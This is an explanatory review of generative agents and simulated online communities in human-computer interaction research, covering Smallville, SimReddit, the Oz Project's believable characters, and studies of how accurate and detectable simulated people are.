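# Generative agents and social simulacra in human-computer interaction research

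## The basic ideas behind simulating people with language models

A generative agent is a simulated person. It consists of a language model, a program that writes text by predicting it, and software that stores the character's memories, draws conclusions from them and makes plans. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, began simulating people with language models in 2022. They started with the members of an imaginary online forum, went on to the residents of a small virtual town, and then tried to reproduce the survey answers of more than a thousand real Americans. Designers want to use such simulations to find an online community's faults before it opens. Social scientists hope to try out questions and policies on simulated people.

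The virtual town, Smallville, had 25 residents, one of whom ran a café. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, gave the café owner, Isabella Rodriguez, an intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, gave one of her regulars a crush on another resident, and scripted nothing else about the event. Over two simulated days Isabella invited her neighbours, the regular asked her crush along, and five guests turned up at the right hour. ("Invited" is shorthand. A language model wrote sentences, and a game engine moved small figures about to match them.)

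Joon Sung Park, the Stanford doctoral student who led the project, did not find the party itself surprising. In an interview for *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he said that characters who each behave like people should also behave like people in a group. He was surprised that a single character could behave like a person at all. The party may be even less surprising given that human writing is full of parties, and almost anyone could continue a story that opens with a café owner planning one. It is harder to keep 25 characters consistent over two days, with each acting only on what they have heard, and a language model does not do this by itself.

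### How a language model writes

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The text that a user or program supplies is called the prompt. Software picks a token according to the probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The context is all the text the model receives at a given step, including the prompt and the model's own output so far.

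Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model first gives each word a score, u. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and it contains one adjustable number, the temperature τ:

p(word) = exp(u(word)/τ) / sum of exp(u/τ) over all the words

| Next word | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
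|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, which makes the text generic and repetitive, while at a very high temperature it picks almost at random.

Simulating people requires some of this randomness, because the same forum with the same members could develop in many ways. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022), which simulated a forum, used a temperature of 0.7 and raised it to 0.8 when a designer asked for alternative versions of a conversation. In the four-word example, that step lowers the chance of "all" only from 51% to 49%. But a forum comment has dozens of tokens, and each choice changes the context for the next, so two runs soon diverge. Temperature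 varies what a given character writes, but a researcher who wants a different character has to change the prompt.

The context window is the most text a model can process at once. Text outside it has no effect on the next token. In 2022 the limit was small enough that Park and colleagues had to drop the oldest posts from long threads. Current models have much larger context windows, but the Smallville team warned that a character's complete record of experiences could distract the model even if it fit.

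### Why one model can write as many people

A language model learns from text written by a huge number of people who disagree with each other. But a single document usually has a single author, and the words so far are evidence about who that author is. A model that uses this evidence predicts the next word better than one that ignores it, so models mostly write like the likely author of the document rather than like an average of everyone.

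Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors held one set of beliefs, a third held a different set, and a third asserted everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labeling which type of author wrote each article. The articles the network produced still fell into three types. 31% fitted the first group, 33% fitted the second, and 36% were consistent only with the authors who asserted everything. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Setting the internal state to the average for the first group made the network produce that group's statements 89% of the time.

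Any beliefs about the disputed statements in this network's output belong to the author implied by the text so far, not to the network itself. Changing the opening of the text changes the implied author.

Real models do the same thing, but less reliably. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a short story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model continued with a prediction that the two would land together. When it described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that Pat was wrong. The same model also contradicted itself in another story, where the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died but, a sentence later, remembered her always making it.

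Language models are especially well suited to simulating online discussion. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) observe in *The Persona Selection Model* that to predict how a thread will continue, a model has to simulate the participants, including their goals, temperaments and writing styles. GPT-3's training data contained plenty of social media posts, some of them abusive. Most developers regard the ability to produce abuse as a defect, but Park and colleagues wanted it because a designer would learn very little from a simulated forum without trolls.

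### Personas, base models and instruction-tuned models

A persona is a short description of a person, included in the prompt so that the model plays that person. In the forum study, a persona could be as brief as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer" or "a struggling musician and a troll". How to use a persona depends on the kind of model.

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large collection of human writing, so it continues documents rather than following instructions. Park and colleagues used the base version of GPT-3 and therefore wrote their prompt as the top of a web page. They named a member, described her, and wrote that she had posted a headline to a certain forum. They stopped where the headline should begin, so that the most likely continuation was the post itself.

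Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on requests paired with good responses, and usually then by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. A user can tell the resulting model to answer as a tennis fan, but the model also has a character of its own. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argue that this later training refines one of the many personas a base model can produce, the helpful Assistant. On that view, when a user asks for a troll, the response comes from the Assistant imitating one. The Smallville residents ran on an instruction-tuned model, the one behind ChatGPT in early 2023. Their creators suspected that the tuning was why husbands and wives spoke to each other like colleagues and why Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion.

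### From a persona to an agent

A persona is enough to generate one forum post, but not to simulate a whole day. When Park and colleagues gave the model a description of Klaus, a Smallville student, along with the time, and asked what Klaus should do now, the model had him eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. Each answer was sensible by itself, but the prompt didn't record that Klaus had already eaten or what he planned to do next.

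The remedy is an agent architecture, the software around a language model that selects the text given to the model and controls how its output is used. In Smallville, this software stored each character's history, selected parts of it for the prompt, and prompted the model to write a plan for the character's day. The same model, with the same internal settings, generated the behavior of all 25 residents. Isabella differed from the others only in the text stored about her.

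The Stanford papers call a simulated person or community a simulacrum (plural simulacra). In 2022, writers on AI alignment forums began using the same word more broadly, for any character or process that a language model creates through its text.

### Why designers wanted simulated people

A designer can test a new screen by drawing it on paper and watching somebody try to use it, but a drawing cannot show how several thousand strangers will treat each other. A dozen recruited testers are not much help either, because a small, friendly group produces no trolls and hardly needs explicit rules. Companies with millions of users can try a change on some of them, but a new community has no users yet, and people have little reason to join an empty one. Its designer therefore has to launch, wait for trouble that affects real people, and write the rules afterwards. *Social Simulacra* addresses this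 problem by letting the designer supply a purpose, some rules and a few sample members, and get back a populated forum to read through.

Park and colleagues stated explicitly that prediction was not their aim. A designer who comes across a plausible kind of nuisance that nobody had thought of can write a rule against it, whether or not it would ever have happened. Reading about a false alarm takes only a few minutes. Simulated members therefore have to be relevant and lifelike, but they don't have to correspond to real people.

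### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Social scientists want simulations that are more than believable. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), Park drew the contrast with Smallville: "If you're designing a new policy, you want your simulations to be accurate." Accuracy can mean two different things, both distinct from the believability that made Smallville famous.

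Believability is how lifelike a character seems to an observer, whether or not any real person would act that way. Researchers measure it by asking people to judge. Individual accuracy is how often a simulation gives the same answer as the particular person it represents, so it can't be measured for an invented character like Isabella. The third aim is for the simulated group as a whole to match the real group's averages, spread of opinion and links between attitudes.

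A simulation that matches more individuals' answers can still represent the group less accurately. Suppose that 60 people in a town of 100 favour a new road and 40 oppose it. A simulation that answers "favour" for everyone matches 60 people but shows no disagreement in the town. One that assigns 60 "favour" and 40 "oppose" answers at random reproduces the split exactly, but matches only 52 people on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

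Simulations based on short personas can be believable while falling well short of the other two aims. In the forum study, each simulated member had a one-line description, and readers trying to tell real Reddit conversations from generated ones were wrong 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the 2026 revision of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 American adults to write a paragraph about themselves. They then had a much newer model answer questions from the General Social Survey as each person, and compared its answers with the person's own. The simulations were right 59.7% of the time, barely better than the 59.3% achieved by giving the sample's most common answer to every question, which requires no information about the individual. When the participants themselves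 were asked again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers.

The simulated answers also did badly as a sample. They varied less than the real ones, and they leaned towards what a person's age, race, gender and politics would suggest and away from what that person had said. The forum and survey results are only loosely comparable, since they come from different models and different tasks. Still, people reading the forum posts probably could not have detected either failure. A reader can tell whether a post sounds like somebody, but can't tell from the text alone whether it sounds like the right person or whether a thousand such posts disagree as much as a thousand people would.

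Much of the field has nevertheless relied on judgments of believability. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* cites a review by Larooij and colleagues in which 22 of 35 simulation papers used believability as their main check, with people or other language models as the judges. This check is adequate for brainstorming and prototypes, but not for claims about whether one intervention would work better than another. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) describes such comparisons as a frequent use of social simulation. Two simulated towns can be equally lifelike even when at most one of them responds to an intervention as a real town would.

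### A short timeline

- 1994: Joseph Bates, *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents*
- 2001: John Laird and Michael van Lent, *Human-Level AI's Killer Application*
- 2020: OpenAI's GPT-3
- 2022: Park and colleagues, *Social Simulacra*; the pseudonymous writer janus, *Simulators*; Andreas, *Language Models as Agent Models*
- 2023: Park and colleagues, *Generative Agents*; Murray Shanahan and colleagues, *Role Play with Large Language Models*
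- 2024: the first version of the study of 1,052 Americans
- 2026: Marks and colleagues, *The Persona Selection Model*; the revised study of the 1,052 by Park and colleagues

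## Believable characters before language models

Believability, the standard that Park and colleagues set for Smallville, comes from the Oz Project, a research group that Joseph Bates led at Carnegie Mellon University from the late 1980s to create interactive stories. Loyall and Bates describe its simulated worlds as places for users to live in, not merely watch, and such worlds need inhabitants. Mateas's *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* distinguishes believable agents, which are characters that act on their own and have rich personalities, from interactive drama, which places an audience among those characters and gives it a story. Earlier programs had also produced stories. James Meehan's Talespin (1976) simulated characters pursuing their goals and printed the result, which resembled a simple Aesop fable, but its user answered questions about the characters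 instead of interacting with them.

### An idea from animation

Bates opened *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents* (1994) with a passage from the Disney animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston about drawings that appear to think, decide and act for themselves, an effect they called the illusion of life. Many artificial intelligence researchers had long wanted to build creatures that seem to think and feel, and animators had been drawing such characters for decades.

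Loyall (1997), in *Believable Agents*, a doctoral thesis from the Oz group, adopted the artists' definition, under which a character is believable if it lets the audience suspend disbelief and convincingly portrays the personality they have come to expect. Believability is different from both realism and intelligence. Thomas and Johnston thought that accurately drawn deer would have ruined *Bambi*, because real deer can hardly act. The Flying Carpet in *Aladdin* has no eyes, limbs or head, and no real counterpart to resemble, yet it plainly has moods and wants things. Elmer Fudd, the hunter whom Bugs Bunny always outwits, would be a worse character if he were cleverer.

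Most research on autonomous agents at the time aimed at solving problems or doing useful work. The Oz group cared more about giving agents emotions, social lives and desires of their own. It also had to program abilities that artists never think about, such as walking and talking at the same time, which a playwright can expect of any actor. Bates, Loyall and Reilly, in *Integrating Reactivity, Goals, and Emotion in a Broad Agent*, therefore called for agents that were "broad, though perhaps shallow", able to do a little of everything.

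### Hap, a language for writing characters

Hap is a programming language for characters, together with the software that runs it. The author gives a character goals, such as amusing itself or stopping a fight. A goal is only a name with some values attached. The software can't reason about what "stop the fight" means, so the goal's meaning comes entirely from the behaviours the author writes for it. A behaviour is a short recipe whose steps are physical actions, small pieces of code or further goals.

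One example in Loyall is a mother of five with the temper of the lead character in the sitcom *Roseanne*. One of her behaviours for stopping a fight has two steps, getting between the two children and telling them to stop, which run at the same time. A precondition allows the behaviour to start only if she feels energetic and the fighters are nearby and are her own children. A context condition makes her give up if they run too far away. A success test ends the first step early if the fight moves around her so that she is already between them.

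Loyall wanted authors to choose these conditions by asking what this particular woman does, whereas a conventional programmer would ask what is likely to stop a fight. The woman may have another behaviour, threatening a beating, whose only condition is that the fighters are related to her, even if the threat seldom works.

As a character runs, Hap keeps the character's current goals and behaviours in a tree, with the initial goals at the top and the possible next steps at the leaves. It repeats a short loop many times a second. It first updates the tree for finished actions, then for changes in the world, and then suspends any goal that conflicts with a more urgent one. If none of that is needed, it carries out one step. When the step is a goal, Hap chooses a behaviour for it, skipping any that have already failed for this goal or whose preconditions are false. It prefers behaviours the author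 marked as more specific and picks at random among those that remain.

### One second of Wolf

The best-known Hap characters are the Woggles, who live in an animated world called *Edge of Intention*. A Woggle is an ellipsoid with two eyes. It can jump, slide, squash itself and look around, and its world resembles a Dr. Seuss landscape with nothing in it to play with except a slide. Hap ran three of them: timid Shrimp, protective Bear, and Wolf, whose original character sketch begins "mean guy". A visitor steered a fourth with a mouse. Loyall traces a little over one second of Wolf's activity:

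1. Nothing urgent is happening, so Hap takes up Wolf's goal of amusing himself, for which the authors wrote seven behaviours. Two drop out at once, because one needs a person standing in front of the screen and the other needs Wolf to feel aggressive. Hap picks at random from the remaining five and gets follow-the-leader.
2. The game needs a follower. Wolf has one behaviour for inviting anybody and a more specific one for inviting somebody he likes. He likes the visitor's Woggle, so Hap chooses the specific one.
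3. Wolf has to go over to his playmate, and Hap sends a jump to his body.
4. The game can't continue until he lands, so Hap spends the time on his other goals. The timer for his next blink runs out, and he closes and opens his eyes in mid-air.
5. Another behaviour, which watches for threats, reports a fight elsewhere. The authors gave Wolf a one-in-three chance of ignoring a fight, but this time he reacts, and Hap adds the goal of ganging up on the victim. In the finished character, reacting to a fight has a priority of 6,000 and amusing himself only 1,000. Ganging up also conflicts with playing, so Hap suspends the game.
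6. Hap can't cancel a jump halfway. It queues a second jump, towards the fight, and the animation software shapes the first landing to lead into it.

The character Wolf sets off towards a playmate, blinks, lands, and then turns away to join a fight. People wrote every part of this behavior, including the probability that he would take an interest, but nobody scripted the sequence.

Even step 5 requires a lot of writing. A Woggle's body provides only low-level facts, such as where another Woggle is and whether it is jumping. For Wolf to react to a threat, someone had to decide what a threat looks like (coming close and then making three fast movements, or puffing up like a cobra) and write a behaviour that recognises it.

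### Em, the emotion model

The characters' emotions came from a second piece of software, Em, by Scott Neal Reilly, another of Bates's students. *Building Emotional Characters for Interactive Drama* gives the artistic reason for it. Readers call an unemotional character in a novel flat, and the Oz group expected people to react the same way to unemotional computer characters. Em draws on a psychological theory by Ortony, Clore and Collins, in which emotions arise from what events mean for a person's goals. In the version the Woggles used, a character is happy when an important goal succeeds, sad when one fails, and afraid when one seems likely to fail. If it credits someone else with the success, it also feels gratitude, and if it blames someone for the failure, it feels anger.

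A character's author sets the importance of each goal, which becomes the starting strength of the resulting emotion. Importance is separate from priority, which determines what the character does first. Loyall illustrates the difference with a child who is sent to take a bath and finds no hot water. The child grins because the bath was a high priority but had little importance to the child.

A character can have several emotions of one kind at once, and Em combines two of strength i and j like this:

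combined strength = log₂(2^i + 2^j)

Two emotions of strength 6 combine to give 7, not 12. Each emotion also loses one point a second. Subtracting 1 from both i and j halves the sum inside the logarithm, so the combined strength falls by one point too. Loyall chose this rule after finding another version hard to work with. An author has to write behaviours that respond to these numbers, and under this rule a strength of 7 means the emotion will last about seven more seconds.

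Authors also write the rules for whom a character blames, since this depends on personality. Wolf blames the other player if a game of follow-the-leader ends early. The failed game makes him sad, and blaming the other player makes him angry. While he leads a game, he glances back at his follower, pausing 1,000 + 9,000 × a/10 milliseconds between glances, where a is his aggression towards the follower on a scale of 0 to 10. He looks back every second when calm but only every ten seconds at full aggression, so he may leave the other Woggle far behind.

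### Whether anyone believed in them

The Oz group showed the Woggles at an exhibition of AI-based art in 1992, and later for about a year at the Boston Computer Museum. The museum's staff estimated that 30,000 people used the exhibit, and told Loyall that some visitors saw only bouncing balls and moved on. Those who understood what they were looking at laughed and usually stayed five to ten minutes, which was long for an exhibit there.

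This evidence is thin because it consists of recollections, with no written records and nothing to compare the Woggles with. People will also spend ten minutes on a good pinball machine, so something other than the characters may have held their attention. Loyall partly answered this objection by pointing out that the world contained almost nothing else of interest, so the characters were probably what kept people there. The thesis treats believability as a subjective judgement, like an audience's judgement of an actor's Macbeth, and doesn't try to measure it experimentally. By contrast, the Smallville team compared their full system with versions that lacked some of its parts.

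### Stories, games and simulated pilots

Oz's interest in story led to *Façade* (2005), which Michael Mateas, a later member of the group, made with Andrew Stern. The player visits Grace and Trip, a couple whose marriage is failing, and talks to them by typing. A descendant of Hap controls the couple's behaviour. A separate program, the drama manager, chooses which short scene comes next so that the tension builds however the player behaves. Mateas and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, later tried writing social rules instead of individual behaviours. Their system Comme il Faut, which powers the high-school game *Prom Week* (2012), adds up all the rules that apply to two characters to work out, for example, how much one wants to flirt with the other. An author can write a rule about jealousy once and apply it to every character in the school.

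Commercial games mostly used simpler methods. A finite-state machine is a list of states and the conditions for moving between them. For example, a guard patrols until he sees the player, then chases, and goes back to patrolling if he loses sight of the player. Ten states can have up to ninety transitions between them. A behaviour tree keeps this manageable by nesting small routines inside larger ones, with checks that decide which branch to run, much as Hap does. Park and colleagues still counted these two methods as the dominant approach in 2023. They are enough for the simple social life of *The Sims*, the game that Smallville's look is modelled on.

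Another line of work started from psychology. A cognitive architecture is a general design for a mind that uses the same memories and the same basic cycle for every task. Allen Newell pioneered the idea, and Soar, which he helped to create, is the best-known example. Programmers used Soar to run an opponent in the shooting game *Quake* and pilots in air-combat training. A related system, ICARUS, also played shooting games. As Park and colleagues describe them, these characters had a short-term and a long-term memory, both of which held symbols rather than sentences. They worked in a cycle of perceiving, planning and acting, in which they took in their surroundings, matched them against a stock of procedures and carried one out.

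The combat pilots had a harder audience than the Woggles. Loyall notes that the pilots were meant to be indistinguishable from human ones to people who might be trying to tell the difference. A museum visitor interacting with Wolf wants to believe in the character. John Laird and Michael van Lent argued in 2001 that games were a good place to develop such characters because they provide a rich world without the trouble of building a robot.

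### Somebody had to write it all

These systems have little in common technically, but in all of them a character could do only what a person had written. This was part of Hap's design, and Loyall describes everything a character can do as a fixed set of behaviours written by its author. Soar's procedures were also written by hand, and Park and colleagues point out that such characters could not come up with new procedures.

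The Woggles show how much work believable characters took. Five people wrote their behaviours in six weeks, which was quick, particularly as three of the five had never used Hap before, but the result was only three wordless characters in a nearly empty world. The team limited the Woggles to five emotions because they wouldn't have had time to write the behaviour to express more. Wolf, one of the Woggles, needed a separate copy of the threat detector for each pair of attacker and victim he was supposed to care about, five in all. He has none for threats made by Shrimp, whom he doesn't take seriously. Some of this duplication is just clumsy programming, and Loyall also gives a more general version of the detector, but deciding what each character would do about a threat is harder to automate.

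Language was a harder problem. The Woggles at the museum didn't talk, and Loyall later built a small grammar in Hap so that they could. In his example, Shrimp wants to ask Bear to play. Because Shrimp is very sad and hopes for a yes, the grammar picks a negative phrasing, and he begins, "Bear, you wouldn't want". Wolf then charges towards him. Shrimp stops, looks, says "uh", shuffles out of the way and finishes, "to play a game over there, would you?" The timing is lovely, and few chatbots since have done anything like it. But the grammar covered very little, and no complete character ever used it. Nobody knew how to build a large grammar that varied with mood and personality. Julia, a program by Michael Mauldin that chatted with people in text-based online worlds, mostly avoided the problem by choosing among replies Mauldin had written in advance.

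### Why learning to win did not help

An obvious alternative to scripting characters by hand is to let them learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to raise the score. By 2019, this method had produced programs that could beat professional players without hand-written tactics, including AlphaStar at *StarCraft II* and OpenAI Five at *Dota 2*.

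Park and colleagues explain that this approach didn't carry over to believable characters because both games are contests, where a score is easy to define. There is no such score for running a café the way Isabella Rodriguez would. People could provide one by rating her days, but this kind of learner plays an enormous number of games, and people would have to watch them to rate them.

Rewards could also train away a character's personality. The mother in Hap shouts at her children because that is what she is like, but rewarding her for ending fights would train her to stop shouting if something else worked better. She would become more effective, which the Oz group had deliberately set aside as a goal. By 2023 many game developers had stopped looking for a solution because the existing methods, though cumbersome, were good enough for the games people were making.

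### What Smallville kept and what it gave up

With a language model, developers no longer had to write most of the characters' behaviour, such as separate routines for eating breakfast, arguing and reconciling. Park and colleagues say that a party like Isabella's in a traditional game would have required scripting tens of characters by hand.

"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" keeps the Oz Project's standard of success and compares its characters to Disney's, which are meant to seem alive without having any real agency. Its agent design returns to ideas from cognitive architectures such as Soar. Wolf, an Oz character, keeps little memory of past events and doesn't plan ahead, because the Hap architecture selects and runs prewritten behaviours. A resident of Smallville, the paper's simulated town, has a long-term memory and makes plans, as a Soar pilot does, but the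 resident's memories and plans are written in ordinary sentences.

They gave up the author's control, which mattered to Loyall. Computer scientists who heard about the Oz work often imagined that it would lead to a machine that produced a finished character from a few dial settings, such as how outgoing the character is and its size. Loyall rejects this idea in his thesis because any setting of the dials fits an infinite number of characters, and an artist wants a particular one. On this view, writing everything by hand is the medium, as brushwork is for a painter, and a tool that saves labour by taking away the details is misguided. The argument is strongest for art and entertainment, which Loyall cared about most. It is much weaker for someone who needs many characters quickly and isn't particular about who they are.

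The author also lost control over the story. Smallville has no drama manager, and nothing else in it ensures that a party succeeds or that a quarrel has consequences. Each resident began as a single paragraph of description, which defines a personality better than adjustable settings did but still leaves most of it unspecified. The model fills in the rest from its training, and the author finds out what the residents are like by running the simulation.

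## The simulated online forum of 2022

Loyall did not want characters whose nature their author could discover only by running them, but a designer planning an online community may want them. Park and colleagues built SimReddit, the forum generator in *Social Simulacra*, for such designers, and posted the paper in August 2022, eight months before Smallville. They modelled the tool on Reddit, a site made up of many separate forums, called subreddits, each with its own topic and rules.

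### How SimReddit writes a thread

SimReddit generates text with davinci, the 2020 base version of GPT-3. It uses a prompt chain, a series of prompts in which the program pastes the model's output from each prompt into the next.

The first step is to create the forum's members. The designer supplies about ten short personas, the program gives them to the model as examples, and the model writes similar ones until there are 1,000. The choice of examples matters a good deal, because if they describe cheerful hobbyists, the model will tend to write more cheerful hobbyists.

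In the second step, the program generates a post. It picks a member and builds a prompt from the persona, the forum's purpose and its rules, laid out in HTML, the code that marks up web pages. The prompt ends just after a tag that opens a piece of text. Because an opening tag on a web page nearly always has a matching closing tag, the model eventually produces one, and the program cuts the text there. Without that cutoff, a base model would go on to write the next post.

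The third step adds replies. After each message, the program adds another reply with a probability of around 0.65, up to a maximum of about eight. Each reply is equally likely to come from a member new to the thread or from someone already in it.

Suppose a designer wants a forum for swapping houseplant cuttings, with a rule against selling. (The members and posts here are invented, but the steps are SimReddit's.) The program picks a nurse who works nights, and the model writes her post asking for a plant that can live in a dark flat. The coin flip produces a reply, and the second draw assigns it to a new member, a bored student and a troll. Given the nurse's post and the student's persona, the model writes his reply, which says that some people shouldn't be trusted with a cactus. Another coin flip produces a second reply, and this time the draw selects someone already in the thread, the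 nurse, who tells him to grow up. The next flip ends the thread. The designer has no rule against insults and may now want to add one.

If the chance of each further reply is fixed at 65%, about 35% of posts would get no reply, the average would be 1.8 replies, and only 3% of threads would reach eight. These figures don't depend on what anybody wrote, so the student's insult is no more likely to start a long quarrel than a polite answer would have been. SimReddit can suggest what an angry reply might look like, but it can't help a designer guess which posts will attract forty of them.

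The members also have no memory. In *Generative Agents*, Park and colleagues describe their forum's personas as "stateless". The nurse can answer the student because his message is in the prompt, but the program keeps no record of their quarrel, so neither will remember it if they meet in another thread the next day. SimReddit therefore shows a designer a thousand members who are all effectively newcomers, with no established reputations or feuds that run for months.

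### Generate, WhatIf and Multiverse

The designer has three functions to work with. Generate fills the forum with posts. WhatIf shows how a conversation might continue if, for example, a moderator warned the student or another member took his side. Multiverse produces alternative versions of a conversation from the same starting point. Writers on alignment forums were also using the word "multiverse" for the many ways any text could continue. All three functions fit the stated aim of showing what could happen rather than predicting what will. Multiverse fits it best, because a designer who has read several endings to the same thread is unlikely to mistake any of them for a forecast.

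Even if a WhatIf thread is believable, an apology from the student after the warning doesn't show that warnings work. As Goyal, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plausible to Causal*, the student might have apologised anyway, and two runs would differ even if the warning had no effect.

They propose running many threads both with and without an intervention, which a simulation makes easy and real life makes impossible, since every real thread unfolds only once. In their worked example, 30% of simulated threads turn into severe harassment when nobody steps in, and 8% do when a bot answers the first uncivil message. Call these rates p₁ and p₀. If the bot never makes a thread worse, two different quantities follow:

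probability that the bot's absence was necessary for the harassment = 1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 0.08/0.30 = 0.73

probability that its absence would have been sufficient = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 1 − 0.70/0.92 = 0.24

The bot would have prevented 73% of the harassment that occurred without it, but only 24% of the threads that stayed civil with the bot would otherwise have turned nasty. A moderator reviewing one ugly thread needs the first figure, and a designer deciding whether to run the bot everywhere needs the second. These figures assume that the bot never backfires, which may not hold because some people react badly to being soothed by a machine.

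Researchers could in principle run such a comparison in SimReddit, but the answer would hold only for simulated members, and Goyal and colleagues insist that anyone reporting such a figure should say so. The simulator becomes useful for policy when its two rates come close to those of a real forum, and nobody had checked this for SimReddit.

### The test on 50 subreddits

Park and colleagues tested whether readers could tell the generated conversations from real ones. They chose 50 subreddits created after the model's release, so that the model couldn't have memorised them, and generated new conversations for each from its description. Each of 200 judges went through 100 pairs of threads, one real and one imitation, and had to say which was real. There were four kinds of imitation, with 50 judges for each.

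| Who or what wrote the imitation | Judges picked wrongly |
|---|---|
| SimReddit | 41% |
| SimReddit without personas | about 34% |
| Paid crowdworkers | 32% |
| SimReddit without the community description | 21% |

Guessing would give 50%. Knowing the forum's purpose made by far the largest difference, about 20 points, and the personas added about seven. Seven points is a respectable gain for a one-line description, though less than the effort of creating 1,000 members might suggest.

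Judges identified the crowdworkers' conversations as fake more often than GPT-3's, even though the crowdworkers were real people. The judges were probably detecting whether a conversation sounded like Reddit, and evidently not whether a human wrote it. A model trained on large amounts of forum text imitates Reddit better than someone paid to write about an unfamiliar hobby. The judges were also crowdworkers, and a regular of one of those subreddits might have been harder to fool.

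Some of SimReddit's 41% may be due to GPT-3 itself rather than the prompt chain. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, had already tested the same davinci model without any members or forum. They showed it three sample texts of one kind, had it write another, and asked people whether each passage came from a person or a machine. Across stories, local news and recipes, people were right 49.9% of the time. They mostly looked at spelling, grammar and style, and some took a feature as proof of a human author when others took it as proof of a machine. Short training raised accuracy to 55% at best. These readers judged passages one at a time, which is harder than comparing two, so the figures aren't exactly comparable with SimReddit's, but davinci could clearly pass for human without a prompt chain.

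A closer repetition, *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), put real Reddit conversations next to generated ones of the same length and structure. It used newer models and gave them no personas, only an instruction to behave like Reddit users. The 203 participants were wrong 39% of the time overall, 44% for Meta's Llama 3 70B and 34% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Many of the most accurate participants said the generated conversations lacked sarcasm and humour, or were too formal, polite or agreeable. Oddly, the error rate was close to that of the 2022 study despite the newer models. GPT-4o also fooled participants less often than Llama, although it was tuned more heavily as a commercial assistant.

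Software can detect generated posts better than people can. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to separate real replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit from replies by nine open models, most of them small. Even after the team had tuned the models and prompts to sound more human, the classifier was right 70–80% of the time. Base models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones. Toxicity was among the strongest signals on all three platforms. Unrealistic toxicity is a problem for a tool meant to warn designers about abuse, which makes the decision to use a base model that could write a convincing troll look sensible.

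### What sixteen designers did with it

A tool for designers can also fail by producing lifelike conversations that teach them nothing. Clark and colleagues recommended asking whether generated text is useful for its purpose instead of whether it sounds human. *Social Simulacra* includes a study of that kind. Sixteen designers used SimReddit on a community design, which consists of a purpose, rules and sample members. After reading the output, 15 of them rewrote one of these parts. Fourteen found the output generally realistic, and 15 noticed parts that seemed unlikely.

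The overlap between those last two numbers is encouraging. Most of the designers evidently believed in the forum as a whole but doubted parts of it, which is about the right attitude toward a brainstorming aid.

The study had no comparison group. People who spend a session thinking about how strangers might misuse their forum will probably want to change something, with or without a simulation. A checklist of common problems, or an hour with an experienced moderator, might have prompted as many revisions, or better ones. No one opened the 16 forums to test whether the new versions worked better than the old.

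*UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) later used simulated participants for a different design problem, finding faults in surveys and experiments before researchers recruit anyone. One draft question asked how often people had come across AI-generated content. A simulated participant who knew little about AI answered "Rarely" because they would probably fail to spot it, while one who knew a lot answered "Often" because they would notice it. The question mixed up how much AI content people had encountered with how much they could recognise, which is a fault even if no real person would reason in quite that way.

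Hazra and colleagues compared their system's criticisms of a study plan with those from a small trial on real people and from a version that examined the plan without simulating anyone. The simulation produced more new criticisms, and better ones, than either. This is perhaps the best support for SimReddit's approach, because a loophole in a forum's rules, like a flaw in a study plan, is real no matter who finds it. But the comparison is limited, because each person reads a fixed survey question alone, while a forum's worst problems tend to come from what people do to each other over time.

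Park and colleagues acknowledge the danger of false negatives, which are problems that arise in the real community but not in the simulation. A false alarm does little harm, but a miss may leave somebody exposed to a campaign of harassment. Some misses are predictable from the way SimReddit works. Its simulated members forget everything between threads, so they can't pursue a grudge or drive someone out over several weeks. A designer who finds no such behaviour in the simulation therefore learns nothing about whether to expect it in the real community.

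Other researchers have continued to use simulation as a design aid. *Prototyping Digital Social Spaces through Metaphor-Driven Design* (Hong, Di Paola and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a user describes a place, such as a personal bar where people share their daily lives. The system turns the description into features like private channels or public feeds and fills the resulting space with simulated members the user can talk to.

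### Realistic text and realistic forums

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, object to judging simulated platforms by their prose at all. They apply an older standard, operational validity, which means that a simulation is accurate enough for its purpose. A test of a platform's design depends on when people react to each other and how the platform's features affect that, and very little on the style of their messages. They do consider side-by-side comparison, the method used for SimReddit, a harder test than showing people one text at a time.

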